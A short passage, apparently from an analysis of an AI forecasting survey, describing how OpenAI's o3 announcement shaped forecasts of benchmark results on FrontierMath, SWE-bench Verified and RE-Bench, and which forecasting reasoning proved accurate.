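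The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Midway through, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. After that, people who followed AI knew that reasoning models worked, and the remaining question was how much they would improve in a year.

Knowing about the new method both helped and misled forecasters. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that people who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that such tasks suited reasoning models and gave quick feedback. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave few real reasons. People in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result, 1.13, fell in their range. The argument about reasoning models also encouraged forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was correct about the direction of progress on both benchmarks, but it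 didn't include an estimate of how large the gains would be.
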